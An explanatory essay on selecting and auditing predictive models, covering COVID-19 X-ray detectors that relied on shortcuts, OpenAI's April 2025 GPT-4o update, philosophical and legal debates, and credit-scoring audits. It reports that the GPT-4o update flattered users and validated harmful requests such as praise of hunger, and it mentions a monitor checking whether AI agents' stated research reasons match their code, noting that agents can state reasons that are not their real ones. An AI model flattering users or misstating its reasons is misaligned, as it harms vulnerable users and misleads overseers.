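Next they trained a separate pair of networks to turn a negative X-ray into one that looked positive, and the reverse. These networks changed the density of the lungs, as real disease would, but they also often added or removed side markers and altered the image borders. The detectors usually gave the altered image the opposite diagnosis.

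Both methods only suggest what a detector uses, so DeGrave and colleagues edited the images directly. They swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative X-ray. This divided the detector's odds of COVID-19 by about 280 for the positive image (a log-odds change of −5.63) and multiplied them by about a million for the negative one (+13.85). As a control, they swapped 1,000 random patches of the same size. The reported p-values imply that none of those patches had as large an effect on the positive image and only about four did on the negative one. In another negative image, moving the shoulders to the top corners multiplied the odds by about 700. These are single illustrative images, so the effect sizes may not be typical.

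Testing at new hospitals would not have exposed every shortcut. DeGrave and colleagues showed that a network can recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-rays passed from front to back or back to front, at hospitals it was not trained on. If more men than women have the disease in both datasets, a detector that uses sex will do fairly well in both. Since half of the performance had already disappeared, and some of the rest probably came from cues like these, they conclude that signs of disease accounted for less than half of the original performance. That inference is reasonable, but they measured only the loss, not how much of the remaining performance came from shortcuts. A network's ability to recognise sex also doesn't prove that the COVID-19 detectors used it.

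Some of this variation comes from training itself, because the same procedure can produce a range of models, as D'Amour and colleagues had found in other settings. For this reason, DeGrave and his co-workers eventually built and audited hundreds of models, according to Physics World's *Machine learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (Zhang, Griner and colleagues, 2023) later added contrast and sharpness to the list of possible cues. Both depend on the X-ray equipment and its settings, and both would be harder to notice on a saliency map than an arrow.

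DeGrave and colleagues could do all this as outsiders because the images and the recipe were public. The origin of the images was public too, but *Machine Learning for COVID-19 Diagnosis and Prognostication* (2021) points out that some popular sets consisted of pictures from journal articles, without the original files, and that many researchers who used them did not acknowledge this.

Knowing which hospital an image came from may not be enough, either. In an earlier study, *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, a network could distinguish portable X-rays from a hospital's wards and from its emergency department with 100% accuracy. Pneumonia was more common in one department than in the other. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, which the researchers noticed only when they looked through the images by hand.

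The X-ray detectors probably did little harm. At least one of those criticised, COVID-Net, reached several hospitals, but according to Imaging Technology News' *Medical AI models rely on shortcuts*, it was unclear whether doctors used it on patients or only for research. DeGrave thought clinical use was rare or nonexistent because doctors had a laboratory test. Not every detector failed, either. One trained on patients from a single clinical site had AUCs of 0.79 to 0.82 on patients from elsewhere, although shared shortcuts could account for part of that performance.

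### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the language model behind ChatGPT, that made it sycophantic (excessively agreeable). According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg example in which a user pretended to have an eating disorder and asked for affirmations celebrating hunger, and ChatGPT wrote them.

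OpenAI generates a candidate model by testing many small changes to the training process separately and combining those that help. For the GPT-4o update, these changes included better use of user feedback, changes related to memory, and newer data. OpenAI trains the combined model partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model writes responses, several reward signals score them, and training makes high-scoring responses more likely. The update added a reward signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

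OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. To see how a small change of weights can do this, suppose the main signal scores an honest reply one point above a flattering one, while the signal from users scores the flattering reply three points higher. With weights of 0.9 and 0.1, the honest reply wins by 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6 points. With weights of 0.7 and 0.3, it loses by 0.2, so training now pushes the model towards flattery even though neither signal's scores have changed. OpenAI does not give its real weights and calls its explanation an early assessment.

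Before the launch, OpenAI had these results:

- Offline evaluations, which test the model on fixed sets of questions about mathematics, coding, personality and so on, generally looked good.
- In an A/B test, which gave the new version to a small share of users, those users seemed to like it.
- Some expert testers, who talk to each new model informally, said its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their concerns were mostly about tone and style, and none of them explicitly named sycophancy.

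OpenAI had no deployment test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for a while. It had to decide whether to withhold the GPT-4o update because of a few subjective impressions, despite good metrics. It launched the update and now says that was the wrong decision.

The A/B test was also a poor check on this update because it counted thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with side-by-side preferences and usage patterns, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of ratings. If users tend to reward flattery, training on their ratings will make the model more flattering, and the resulting model will do well in the test. The test users may have been entirely new, so this is not leakage in the ordinary sense, but the test had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI's first, shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributes the problem to too much focus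 on short-term feedback.

The rollout began on 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see from user complaints and its own monitoring that the model was not behaving as intended. That night it changed the instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

Users could see the model's flattery, but only OpenAI could say why it had released the model. Simon Willison, a software developer, had criticised OpenAI's first account as relatively thin, but Willison (2025) likened the second to a good postmortem after a service outage. The second account is unusually frank about the decision, but it omits details an outsider would need to check it, such as the size of the A/B test, the margin by which users preferred the model, the number of testers who had doubts, and the scores of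 any alternative versions.

OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its deployment process, give more weight to hands-on testing, and sometimes let volunteers try a model before release. It also said it would announce even small updates and list their known limitations. It had announced the GPT-4o update poorly because it expected the effects to be subtle.

### What a better selection record would have exposed

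Chance in the model search seems to have played only a small part in these failures. Google's model did better on held-out weeks than on the weeks used to fit it. The X-ray networks did well on held-out images, and the users in OpenAI's test apparently liked the new version. More test data of the same kind would probably have confirmed all three choices, because a poor cue worked as well as a good one in those data.

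| Case | What a fuller selection record could have exposed | What it could not have exposed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Google Flu Trends | Heavy reliance on searches about complications, and no comparison with a projection from older CDC figures | How people would search during a pandemic |
| COVID-19 detectors | A separate source for each diagnosis | Which cues the networks used, and how well they would do at a new hospital |
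| GPT-4o update | No test for sycophancy, and doubts among the testers | How strongly the model would flatter users |

The X-ray problem would have been the easiest to catch. Counting the images by source and diagnosis would have revealed it before any training, because some combinations had no images. But a record of sources would have made Dataset II look much safer than it was. DeGrave and colleagues had to test networks trained on it with images from elsewhere to find that they also failed, and had to inspect and edit images to find out why.

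About two months before the pandemic reached the United States, Ginsberg and colleagues published a table of the search topics in Google's model, in which flu complications had the largest search volume. A flu specialist could have asked whether a new strain would prompt the same searches. But nobody could have tested this because, as Cook and colleagues note, the data contained no outbreak outside the normal season. Full disclosure of the search terms would have helped more to diagnose the later errors than to prevent the first one.

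The people at OpenAI who approved the launch already knew about the testers' doubts. Comparing a list of intended behaviours with the available tests would have shown them that no launch test covered sycophancy, which OpenAI's published guidelines for its models discourage. Measuring it would have required a dedicated test, because more user ratings would only have made the wrong answer look more certain. OpenAI has since committed to blocking a launch over such doubts even when the A/B results are good.

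## Philosophical and legal arguments over explaining the selection

When OpenAI launched its GPT-4o update, it put good test results ahead of doubts its testers could not fully explain. Philosophers and lawyers have long disagreed about whether good results are enough to justify using a model. Some think reliable performance is enough. Others also want outside evidence about what the model represents, a model that people can read, or an account of how someone built it. Most of them wrote about finished models, so applying their arguments to the choice among candidates takes some extra work.

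### Reliability as reason enough

Doctors used aspirin for some seventy years before researchers worked out how it relieves pain. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that hospitals should treat opaque models the same way. Grote (2023) summarises his argument in *The Allure of Simplicity*: medicine and machine learning both produce tools that work before anyone knows why, and explanations of how they work are often wrong, especially for models, which learn associations rather than causes. On this view, a hospital should judge a model as it judges a drug, preferably by a randomised trial that measures whether patients do better.

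This argument seems even stronger when applied to selection. A drug company may screen thousands of compounds and take one to trial. Doctors don't need to know why that compound was chosen, because luck in the screening can't inflate its results in new patients. Similarly, luck in choosing among 720 candidates can't inflate the chosen model's results on the lender's untouched test set.

Juan Manuel Durán and Karin Jongsma defended a broader version in 2021. They would trust a model based on validation, robustness checks, its record in earlier uses and expert knowledge. Grote considers these conditions sensible but too vague to apply. Durán and Jongsma's formal definition also requires only that a reliable model be more likely to be right than an unreliable one, so a model that is right 56% of the time could qualify by beating one that is right 55% of the time.

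The main objection is that a trial covers only the conditions it sampled. Researchers often claim that drug trial results carry over to ordinary patients if the trial represented them well, although philosophers dispute how far this holds. A model can fail in another hospital in the same city because the cameras, the patients or the labels differ. Grote cites a system for detecting diabetic eye disease that outperformed specialists during its development. At a hospital in Thailand, it could not grade many images because the lighting was poor.

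A defender of London's view can reply that hospitals should test a model wherever they use it, and keep testing it. That works well when outcomes arrive quickly, but the lender waits two years to learn whether a borrower defaulted. Even so, transparency cannot replace testing, since Grote accepts that it is neither necessary nor sufficient for a model to work elsewhere.

### Evidence from outside the model

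In 1971, the economist Thomas Schelling published a simple model of segregation that anyone can run with two kinds of coins on a checkerboard. If more than 70% of a coin's neighbours are of the other kind, it moves to the nearest free square. The board ends up segregated, although the rule allows coins to stay in mixed neighbourhoods.

Sullivan (2022), in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, uses Schelling's model of segregation to distinguish understanding a model from understanding the world. Schelling showed how mild preferences could produce segregation. Whether they do so in real cities depends on why people move. Researchers tested this only some twenty years later and found limited support for the model. Sullivan calls a lack of evidence connecting a model to its subject "link uncertainty".

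She then compares three neural networks that are about equally opaque:

| What the network predicts | Evidence for the link | What people can learn from it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Melanoma, from photographs of skin | Strong, since doctors already use a mole's appearance to decide whether to investigate | Why a particular mole needs attention |
| 78 medical conditions, from patients' records | Partial, since the network seems to rely in part on doctors' earlier decisions to order tests | That records can predict disease, but not why a patient develops it |
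| Sexual orientation, from photographs on dating sites | Weak, since the photographs also show grooming and posing, and other research disputes the proposed biological cause | At most, that such a prediction is possible |

Because the opacity is similar in all three and the understanding is not, Sullivan concludes that link uncertainty is the main obstacle to understanding.

However, outside evidence supports a model only if the model relies on the features that the evidence concerns. Decades of research on moles don't support a classifier that relies on surgical ink. Someone therefore has to look inside the classifier, or at least probe it, to check what it uses. Sullivan accepts some of this and thinks saliency maps and similar methods can provide a rough check.

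Her second paper, *Inductive Risk, Understanding, and Opaque Machine Learning Models* (Sullivan 2022), argues that the greater the inductive risk, the more outside evidence a model needs and the more certain people must be about what it relies on. Inductive risk is the risk of harm from accepting a false hypothesis or rejecting a true one. These requirements are low for a network that reads handwritten digits but high for the sexual-orientation network, because people have used claims about faces and character to justify racism and eugenics. Its developers' saliency maps showed that it relied heavily on features such as make-up and hairstyle, which have nothing to do with the facial structure their theory was about.

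Stakes also affect how data are labelled. A study of racial bias in American police stops used records that gave each driver's race as the officer perceived it. The researchers suggested that a third party could classify drivers from licence photographs instead. Sullivan argues that choosing between these labels involves political and social values as well as accuracy. If a team trained models on such records, every validation score would depend on that choice.

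If outside studies showed that applicants often misstate their incomes, the lender would have a reason to prefer the bank-income model to the stated-income model, even though their validation scores are equal. But the studies would only justify keeping the bank-income model. They could not explain why the analyst originally picked it if the reason was a lucky score.

### The prediction-explanation fallacy

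People also use winning models to learn about the world, for example by using the lender's model to infer what causes default. Del Giudice (2024) warns in *The Prediction-Explanation Fallacy* against using a model optimised for prediction as an explanation without considering what the optimisation may have distorted.

One distortion comes from shrinking coefficients to avoid overfitting. Suppose the true effect of debt on risk is 1, and a small dataset gives an unbiased estimate with a standard error of 1. If the analyst multiplies the estimate by c, then

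expected squared error = (1 − c)² + c²

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. With no shrinkage (c = 1) the error is 1, and with c = 0.5 it is 0.5. A search that tunes the shrinkage by validation score will tend to select the halved estimate because it predicts better. Anyone who reads the effect from that model will, on average, think that debt matters half as much as it does. With a standard error of 0.1, the best c is 0.99 and the distortion almost disappears.

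Some methods go further and set many coefficients to exactly zero. Del Giudice describes a 2019 study that used the shape of the cortex to distinguish men's brains from women's with 97% accuracy. The researchers then presented the few regions that the model relied on as the main differences between the sexes, but their method had already assumed that only a few regions would matter. Another team reached 93% accuracy and avoided this mistake by using its predictive models only to classify brains and describing the differences with a separate analysis.

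Reviewers committed the fallacy in reverse when they noticed that successful classifiers relied on different brain regions and took this as evidence that no consistent set of differences exists. Del Giudice points out that equally accurate models often rely on different features, so their disagreement doesn't show whether a consistent set exists. Similarly, default may have stable causes even if a different set of features is selected in each of the lender's five outer folds.

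A model optimised for prediction can also explain well, for example when only a few features matter and the method assumes so. Del Giudice also accepts that people who commit the fallacy may still reach a true conclusion. He asks researchers to show that the assumptions fit the subject, which a validation score can't establish.

### Models that people can read

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that high-stakes decisions should use models that people can understand directly, partly because explanations added afterwards are weak. Grote cites a 2018 experiment in which saliency maps often looked much the same for a trained network and an untrained one with random weights. Such a map can't be showing what the trained network learned. A readable model doesn't need a separate explanation that might be wrong. Accurate simple models exist for many problems, so using one may reduce accuracy only slightly.

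Grote agrees with much of this but doubts that it fully applies to healthcare. The breakthroughs in diagnosis from medical images all came from deep neural networks, and he thinks a regression or decision tree is unlikely to match them. He therefore distinguishes strong interpretability, which uses simple models, from moderate interpretability, which builds readable parts into a neural network. He considers moderate interpretability the most promising for medicine.

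Grote's main example is a 2021 network that assesses breast lesions in mammograms. It compares the edge of a lesion with typical examples learned partly from radiologists' annotations and highlights the regions it used, so a doctor can check whether the comparison makes sense. The network's AUC was about seven points below the radiologists' 0.91, and Grote notes that it remains to be shown whether doctors would make fewer mistakes with it. The distinction between a readable network and an explained one is also blurry, since it may make little difference whether a highlighting step is built into the network's last layers or added on top.

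Grote cites research in which people struggled to spot errors even in quite simple models because they had too much information to take in.

A model's readability explains at most part of why someone chose it. If a lender allows only scorecards, that rule explains why it didn't use boosted trees, but not why it picked one scorecard over the others. Singh and Castillo's 78 scorecards for predicting reoffending were all readable, yet they disagreed about roughly 30% of people.

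Readability makes the choice of model easier to challenge. An applicant who can see that a scorecard uses her stated income can ask why it doesn't use her bank records. Readability may also lead to more unrecorded choices, because an analyst who can read the candidate models may reject some whose weights look odd. Those rejections may well improve the final model, but they won't appear in a table of validation scores.

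### Accounting for the process

In *Playing with the Data* (2017), the legal scholars Lehr and Ohm argue that lawyers have looked at the wrong part of machine learning. They divide the work into eight stages, which involve choices that a lender might have to defend.

| Stage | A choice by the lender |
| --- | --- |
| 1. Problem definition | Counting defaults within two years |
| 2. Data collection | Using past borrowers, which leaves out people it refused |
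| 3. Data cleaning | Replacing missing incomes with the median |
| 4. Summary statistics review | Dropping a feature after looking at a plot |
| 5. Data partitioning | Setting aside 2,000 loans for testing |
| 6. Model selection | Considering boosted trees but not neural networks |
| 7. Model training | Setting the range of the grid and stopping after two rounds |
| 8. Model deployment | Deciding how often to retrain |

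Lehr and Ohm call the first seven stages "playing with the data" and the deployed system "the running model". They use "model selection" to mean picking a type of model. Analysts can seldom predict which type will be most accurate, so they often compare several during training. The choice among the lender's 720 candidates therefore spans the sixth and seventh stages, with frequent movement between the two.

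Lehr and Ohm argue for looking earlier on practical grounds, since people make most of the decisions before deployment and rules can change those decisions then. They suggest keeping records of the work, perhaps even with keystroke loggers, and banning the least explainable models where a decision could deprive someone of liberty or life. They also doubt that a person who reviews the finished model's outputs can do much about bias, and expect that person to end up approving them routinely.

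They recommend recording, among other things, how serious each kind of error is considered. In one project they describe, which predicted domestic violence after an arrest, the people involved considered a missed case ten times as bad as a false alarm. With that weighting, it makes sense to flag anyone whose probability of violence is above 1/11, or about 9%. An auditor who found only the 9% cut-off in the deployed file could not tell where it came from.

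Lehr and Ohm also sort the reasons that people ask of a model into four kinds:

- which changes to a person's details would have changed her result
- what the model was built to optimise
- which features matter most
- how the prediction rises or falls with each feature

They call the first unattainable because nobody can change a person's age or sex and hold the rest of her life constant, though an analyst can easily change one number in the model's input and see how the output changes. They consider the second too superficial for most legal purposes and prefer the last two, but those describe the finished model. If an applicant asks why the lender uses boosted trees, the second comes closest to an answer, because the lender chose them for having the highest AUC.

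Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas have argued that describing a model's rules is different from justifying them. To judge whether the rules are defensible, people need to know how the developers built the model and why they made their choices. American credit law, by contrast, focuses on the reasons for each refusal.

The difficulty for this view is that a complete account may contain no good reason. The lender's record might show only that the trees scored 0.002 higher than the regression. That record would be accurate and complete, but it would not justify refusing someone the regression would have accepted. People may also write more convincing reasons than they had if they expect an auditor to read them. But the record would at least show how close the two scores were, and the lender could then decide whether to use some other standard to choose between the models.

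### Which part of the process is opaque

People in these debates use "opaque" for several different things. The philosopher Kathleen Creel distinguished three kinds of transparency in 2020. Functional transparency means knowing how a system works as a whole, structural transparency means knowing how the code carries this out, and run transparency means knowing what happened on a particular occasion. Her categories suit the search as well as the model it produces:

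| Transparency | Of the lender's model | Of the search that chose it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Functional | How predicted risk depends on the 30 features | It scores 720 candidates and takes the highest average AUC |
| Structural | How the software combines the trees | Whether the code screens features inside each fold |
| Run | How this applicant got her score | Which folds, seeds and scores led to the trees winning |

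The model's several hundred trees make functional transparency hard to achieve, but anyone with the model file can rerun a single prediction. The search's rule, by contrast, fits in one sentence, but without saved scores and seeds, nobody may be able to recover what happened. The analyst's decisions between the two grids weren't part of any program, so even perfect transparency about the software would not reveal them.

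Another distinction is between opacity in inference and opacity in training. A model is opaque in inference if an expert can't tell by inspecting it why an input produces a certain output, and opaque in training if an expert can't tell how the training data produced its parameters. Naive Bayes, a simple classifier that estimates a separate probability for each feature, can be opaque in inference but not in training. With a million features, it is too big for anyone to take in, but each probability is easy to calculate from the training data. Neural networks are usually opaque in both ways, partly because their parameters depend on the random starting weights and the order of the training cases.

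Neither distinction covers the choice among candidates. Training explains how a candidate got its parameters, but not why the analyst proposed it or why it was selected. A scorecard with five features can be clear in both inference and training, and the lender may still not know why it has those five.

### Where the views part

The four views conflict less than they seem to, because they address different questions. London asks whether to use a model, while Sullivan says her second paper is about understanding, not deployment. Nobody in the debate would object if the lender tested its model in new conditions, looked for outside evidence, used a scorecard and kept a full record.

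They do disagree about how well a good test result predicts performance in new conditions, though more evidence could settle this. Grote expects models built with medical knowledge to perform better in new places, which may be right. But simplicity alone doesn't guarantee this, since even a logistic regression did worse when DeGrave and colleagues tested it on X-rays from elsewhere.

Evidence can't fully settle whether to use the more accurate model when nobody can interpret it. A follower of London would use it if trials showed that patients did better. Grote prefers a model whose behaviour is stable and well understood to one that performs brilliantly in some conditions and fails badly in others. He acknowledges that this may be a value judgement.

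The sharpest disagreement is over ties. Suppose two scorecards do equally well in every trial, have the same outside support and are equally easy to read, but only one would accept the applicant. If only results matter, the lender can toss a coin, because neither choice leads to more defaults. But if the lender owes the applicant a justification for the rule that refused her, a coin toss doesn't provide one, even if the lender records it carefully.

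## Audits of selected models, and selection by audit

An outside auditor can investigate how well the lender's model works and how it was selected. She has four main checks, some of which need only the finished model, while others need the data and code used to develop it.

| Check | Access needed | What it establishes | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Score the model on fresh, sealed data | The model's outputs, and labelled cases that the lender has never seen | How well the model predicts in the conditions sampled | Why it predicts well, and why the lender chose it |
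| Run stress tests | The model's outputs, and some idea of what might go wrong | Whether this model has a particular weakness | Weaknesses that nobody thought to test |
| Inspect or re-run the search | Code, development data, selection record and computing time | Whether the stated reasons are true, and how easily another candidate could have won | Whether those reasons are good ones |
| Compare near-equal models | The candidates, or the data and code to train them again | Which decisions and explanations depend on the choice of model | Which of the models is right |

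### Scoring on sealed data

To measure the model's accuracy, the auditor needs loans that played no part in the search. She keeps the outcomes to herself, runs the model once and reports the result. If she has 2,000 such loans and the model gets about 80% right, the standard error is 0.9 percentage points, so she can state the accuracy to within about 1.8 points.

The outcomes of new loans aren't known for two years, so it is quicker to set aside some existing loans before the search starts and have someone outside the modeling team hold them. The lender's 2,000 test loans would work if an outsider had held them from the beginning.

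A sealed test is much less informative if the lender can keep trying. Suppose the auditor tests each model on 2,000 new loans and requires 80% accuracy. A model whose true accuracy is 79% will pass by luck about 14% of the time. If the lender retrains with a new random seed after each failure, ten equally accurate models have a 77% chance of producing at least one pass. Testing every model on the same 2,000 loans makes a lucky pass less likely, because the models mostly fail on the same cases, but it is adaptive reuse. In either case, the auditor should report how many models the lender submitted as well as the result.

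### Stress tests

The stated-income and bank-income models are equally accurate on past loans, so a sealed test can't separate them. An auditor could instead raise every stated income by 20% and count the decisions that change. None would change in the bank-income model. She could also run both models on loans from a recession, or from a region where the lender has just opened.

She has to test the exact file the lender will use, because refitting or calibrating a model can change how it does on stress tests.

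It also helps to fix the tests and the pass marks in advance. If the auditor runs 20 independent tests at the 5% significance level on a model with no weaknesses, there is a 64% chance of at least one false alarm. Even if 300 random cases of some kind produce no failures, the true failure rate for such cases could be as high as 1%, at 95% confidence.

A stress test shows that a weakness exists but not how often it will matter. If the stated-income model fails when applicants exaggerate by 20%, the lender still needs to know how many of them do.

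### Inspecting and re-running the search

With the code, the data and the selection record, an auditor can test the lender's account of why the boosted trees won. She could proceed like this:

1. Run the search with the original seeds and check that it returns the deployed model.
2. Shuffle the outcomes among the borrowers and run the whole search inside nested cross-validation. There is now nothing to learn, so the AUC should be close to 0.5. A clearly higher value means that held-out labels are leaking into the selection.
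3. Restore the outcomes, run the search with new seeds and new folds, and count how often the trees win.
4. Repeat this on random subsets of 8,000 loans, to see whether the choice depends on a few borrowers.

The shuffle would expose correlation screening on the full dataset. It would miss a feature that reveals the outcome, because shuffling also breaks the link between the two. Someone has to read through the features to find any like that.

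The main burden is computing time. One search takes 3,601 training runs, so 100 searches take 360,100. At ten seconds per run, that is about 1,000 hours on one machine, although the auditor can divide the work among many.

Rerunning an analysis cannot recover unrecorded choices, so the record has to exist before the audit. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) describes one of the fullest examples of such a record. In that study, AI agents searched for ways to retrain language models so that they would deceive, flatter or otherwise misbehave less. Before training anything, an agent had to write a short paper explaining its method, reasons and data. The system froze the paper before any result came in, so the agent could not adjust its reasons afterwards. A language model acting as a monitor compared the paper with the code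 and rejected the method if they differed in any important way. A shared leaderboard kept the scores of all the methods.

A lender could do much the same with its analysts. They would state in the frozen paper why they proposed boosted trees, and the leaderboard would show that the regression came within 0.002. But an agent or analyst can still write a respectable reason that isn't the real one, and comparing it with the code won't reveal that.

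### Reporting how near-equal models differ

An auditor can also compare the decisions that all candidates within a stated margin of the winner make on the same applicants. For the applicant whom the lender refused, the auditor might report that 11 of the 25 candidates within 0.005 of the best AUC would have accepted her. The auditor would also have to explain how the search for those 25 was done, since a different search could return models that disagree more.

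To explain the models, an analyst can report the range of each feature's importance across them. Any differences may come from the attribution method, so the analyst should confirm them by changing the features directly.

A lender that learns 11 models would accept an applicant and 14 would refuse still has to decide what to do. It could send such cases to a person, who may have better information than the models, or it could try to bring the models into agreement.

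### Resolving disagreement within a Rashomon set

*Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set* (Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin, January 2026) proposes three methods for making models with nearly equal performance agree. All three use validation data to edit predictions or labels.

Outlier correction looks for cases whose recorded outcome strongly contradicts the average prediction of the good models. In the training data, it flips the label and retrains the models. In the validation data, it replaces the label with the average prediction.

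Local patching works on one model at a time. For each new case, it finds the most similar validation cases and checks whether the model's errors there mostly have the same sign. If so, it shifts the prediction to compensate, as long as the shift doesn't worsen the predictions for those similar cases.

Pairwise reconciliation works on two models at once. It builds on an argument that Roth and colleagues made in 2023: if two models give clearly different risks for the same group of cases, at least one of them must be wrong about that group, and data on the group can show which. The procedure is:

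1. Find the two models whose predictions differ most on the validation data.
2. Collect the cases where one model's prediction exceeds the other's by more than a set amount. Do the same in the opposite direction, and keep the larger group.
3. Find which model has the larger squared error on that group.
4. Shift that model's predictions for the group by a constant, partly towards the actual outcomes and partly towards the average of all the models.
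5. Keep the shift only if it reduces the squared error by a minimum amount. If it does, apply the same shift to new cases where these two models disagree in the same direction.
6. Repeat with other pairs until the models nearly agree or no shift helps.

The size of the shift is

z = λ(average outcome − model's average prediction) + (1 − λ)(average of all models − model's average prediction)

where λ sets how much weight the outcomes get. Suppose that on some group of loans, the boosted trees predict an average default risk of 30% and the logistic regression 18%, while 26% of the borrowers defaulted and all the models together average 24%. The regression is further off. With λ = 0.5, its shift is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 6 = 7 points, which takes its average to 25%. An applicant to whom it had given a 15% risk now gets 22%. If the lender refuses anyone above 20%, the regression would have accepted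 her before the correction and refuses her after it.

Haghighat and colleagues tested the methods on four public datasets. For each, they trained models of five types and kept the 25 with the lowest squared error on the validation data. They counted two models as disagreeing about a case if their predicted probabilities differed by more than five percentage points. The table shows percentage changes relative to averaging the 25 predictions.

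| What the models predict | Disagreement after pairwise reconciliation | Accuracy after pairwise reconciliation | Accuracy of the best single model |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income above $50,000 | −99.7% | +0.28% | +0.37% |
| Rearrest within two years | −99.8% | −0.73% | +0.43% |
| Whether someone moved home | −90.5% | +0.99% | −0.06% |
| Travel time to work | −96.1% | +2.58% | +2.61% |

Adding the other two methods gave similar reductions in disagreement, of 88% to 99%. So reconciliation removes nearly all the disagreement with little loss of accuracy, but a lender that only wanted accuracy could usually have kept its best single model.

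Local patching was less convincing. Used alone, it reduced accuracy on all four datasets, and Haghighat and colleagues think this may be because it used only five similar cases. It helped mainly on a measure that averages the absolute difference between each prediction and the outcomes of 30 similar validation cases. But this measure, on which lower is better, rewards overconfidence. If 20% of similar borrowers default, an accurate prediction of 20% has an average difference of 0.32, while a prediction of 0% has 0.20. That may be why a simple majority vote among the 25 models improved the measure more than any of the new methods on every dataset.

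Outlier correction raises a different concern for the lender. A borrower with a 5% risk who defaults may simply have had bad luck, and the record of her default is correct. Flipping such labels trains the models to predict that low-risk borrowers never default. An auditor would also want to know that the lender had changed recorded outcomes.

The methods reduce disagreement only within the set of models they start with. If all 25 models underestimate the risk of self-employed borrowers, their predictions agree, so reconciliation doesn't correct the error. A different 25 might converge on different predictions. The lender should therefore report the disagreement before reconciliation as well as after it. The applicant's case was close before reconciliation, and the models' later agreement on refusal adds no evidence about her beyond what the validation loans supplied.

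### What the law asks for

The EU's AI Act classes the credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system has to draw up technical documentation for it, and Annex IV of the Act lists the contents. According to the European Commission's *Annex 4*, these include:

- the key design choices, with the reasons and assumptions behind them
- what the system is designed to optimise for
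- decisions about trade-offs made to meet the Act's other requirements
- the validation and testing procedures, and the main characteristics of the data used
- the measures of accuracy, robustness and potentially discriminatory impact
- test logs, and test reports that the responsible people have dated and signed

This covers much of a selection record. The lender would have to say that it optimised AUC and, arguably, justify choosing boosted trees over a regression as a key design choice. But the list does not mention rejected candidates. A regulator might read "test logs" to include the scores of the other 719 models, or might accept the winner's logs alone. The documentation is also meant for regulators, so the applicant would not normally see it.

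These duties don't apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which amends the Act, came into force on 27 July 2026, as Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* explains. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) reports that the amendment moved the high-risk deadlines to 2027 and 2028. Stand-alone systems such as credit scoring have until 2 December 2027, and AI built into regulated products, such as medical devices, has until 2 August 2028.

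In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires a lender that refuses credit to give its main reasons. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, requires those reasons to accurately describe the factors the lender actually scored, even if their connection with creditworthiness isn't clear to the applicant. However, the lender doesn't have to explain how or why a factor counted against her. For example, it can write "length of residence" without saying that hers was too short.

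The commentary also allows several ways of picking the reasons. A lender can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. These can give different answers:

| | Debt | Income |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The applicant's points | 20 | 30 |
| Average for people who just passed | 30 | 34 |
| Average for all applicants | 32 | 45 |

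She falls furthest short on debt, by 10 points, when compared with people who just passed, and on income, by 15, when compared with all applicants. The lender may use either method, and in both cases the notice concerns the model the lender used. The commentary does not require the lender to disclose that another model scored almost as well, or that the other model would have accepted her.

In 2022 and 2023, the CFPB issued circulars that applied these rules to complex algorithms. In one, it said that lenders could not tick reasons on the Bureau's sample form unless those were the true and specific ones. The Bureau withdrew the 2022 circular on 12 May 2025 (CFPB, *Withdrawn Guidance*) and the 2023 circular in the same withdrawal (Forvis Mazars, *The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau Withdraws 67 Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements*, 2025). The consumer-law group NCLC (2025) points out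 that this left the statutes, regulations and official interpretations unchanged, so lenders must still give accurate reasons.

Regulation B used to bear directly on the choice between near-equal models, because for almost fifty years it recognised disparate impact. As the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) describes the rule, a lender could be liable for a practice that harmed a protected group, even unintentionally, if the practice had no legitimate justification or if a less discriminatory alternative existed. A Rashomon set is a natural place to look for such an alternative. If two models predict default equally well and one refuses far fewer women, a lender would find it hard to justify using the other.

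On 22 April 2026, the Bureau removed this test from Regulation B and stated that the Equal Credit Opportunity Act does not recognise disparate-impact liability, according to CFPB's *12 CFR Part 1002*. The new rule still covers neutral-looking criteria that a lender intentionally uses as a stand-in for a protected characteristic to favour or disadvantage people. The National Fair Housing Alliance and three other plaintiffs have sued to overturn the rule. They did not ask the court to suspend it in the meantime, and Consumer Finance Monitor (2026) reports that it took effect on 21 July. Both sides will file arguments until 12 January 2027, so a ruling before then is unlikely.

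For now, Regulation B does not require a lender to search for a less discriminatory model. Home loans may be different, because the Supreme Court has read the Fair Housing Act to allow disparate-impact claims, as Consumer Financial Services Law Monitor's *Consumer Advocacy Groups and Other Plaintiffs Challenge CFPB's Regulation B* (2026) notes. The change may already be affecting lenders. Two of the plaintiffs are consultancies that help lenders test for discrimination, and they claim to have lost work as clients reorganised in response to the rule. They have an interest in saying so, but their claim suggests that lenders ran these searches largely because of the legal duty.

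### Choosing the model that passes

When a lender searches for the least discriminatory model, the fairness audit becomes part of the selection, and its result is subject to the same selection bias as any other winning score. Suppose 25 candidates all have the same true gap in approval rates between men and women. The lender measures each gap on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, of whom it approves about 70%. If the candidates' measurement errors have a correlation of 0.9, the smallest measured gap will be about 1.3 points too small. Measuring the selected model's gap again on a fresh sample would correct this bias.

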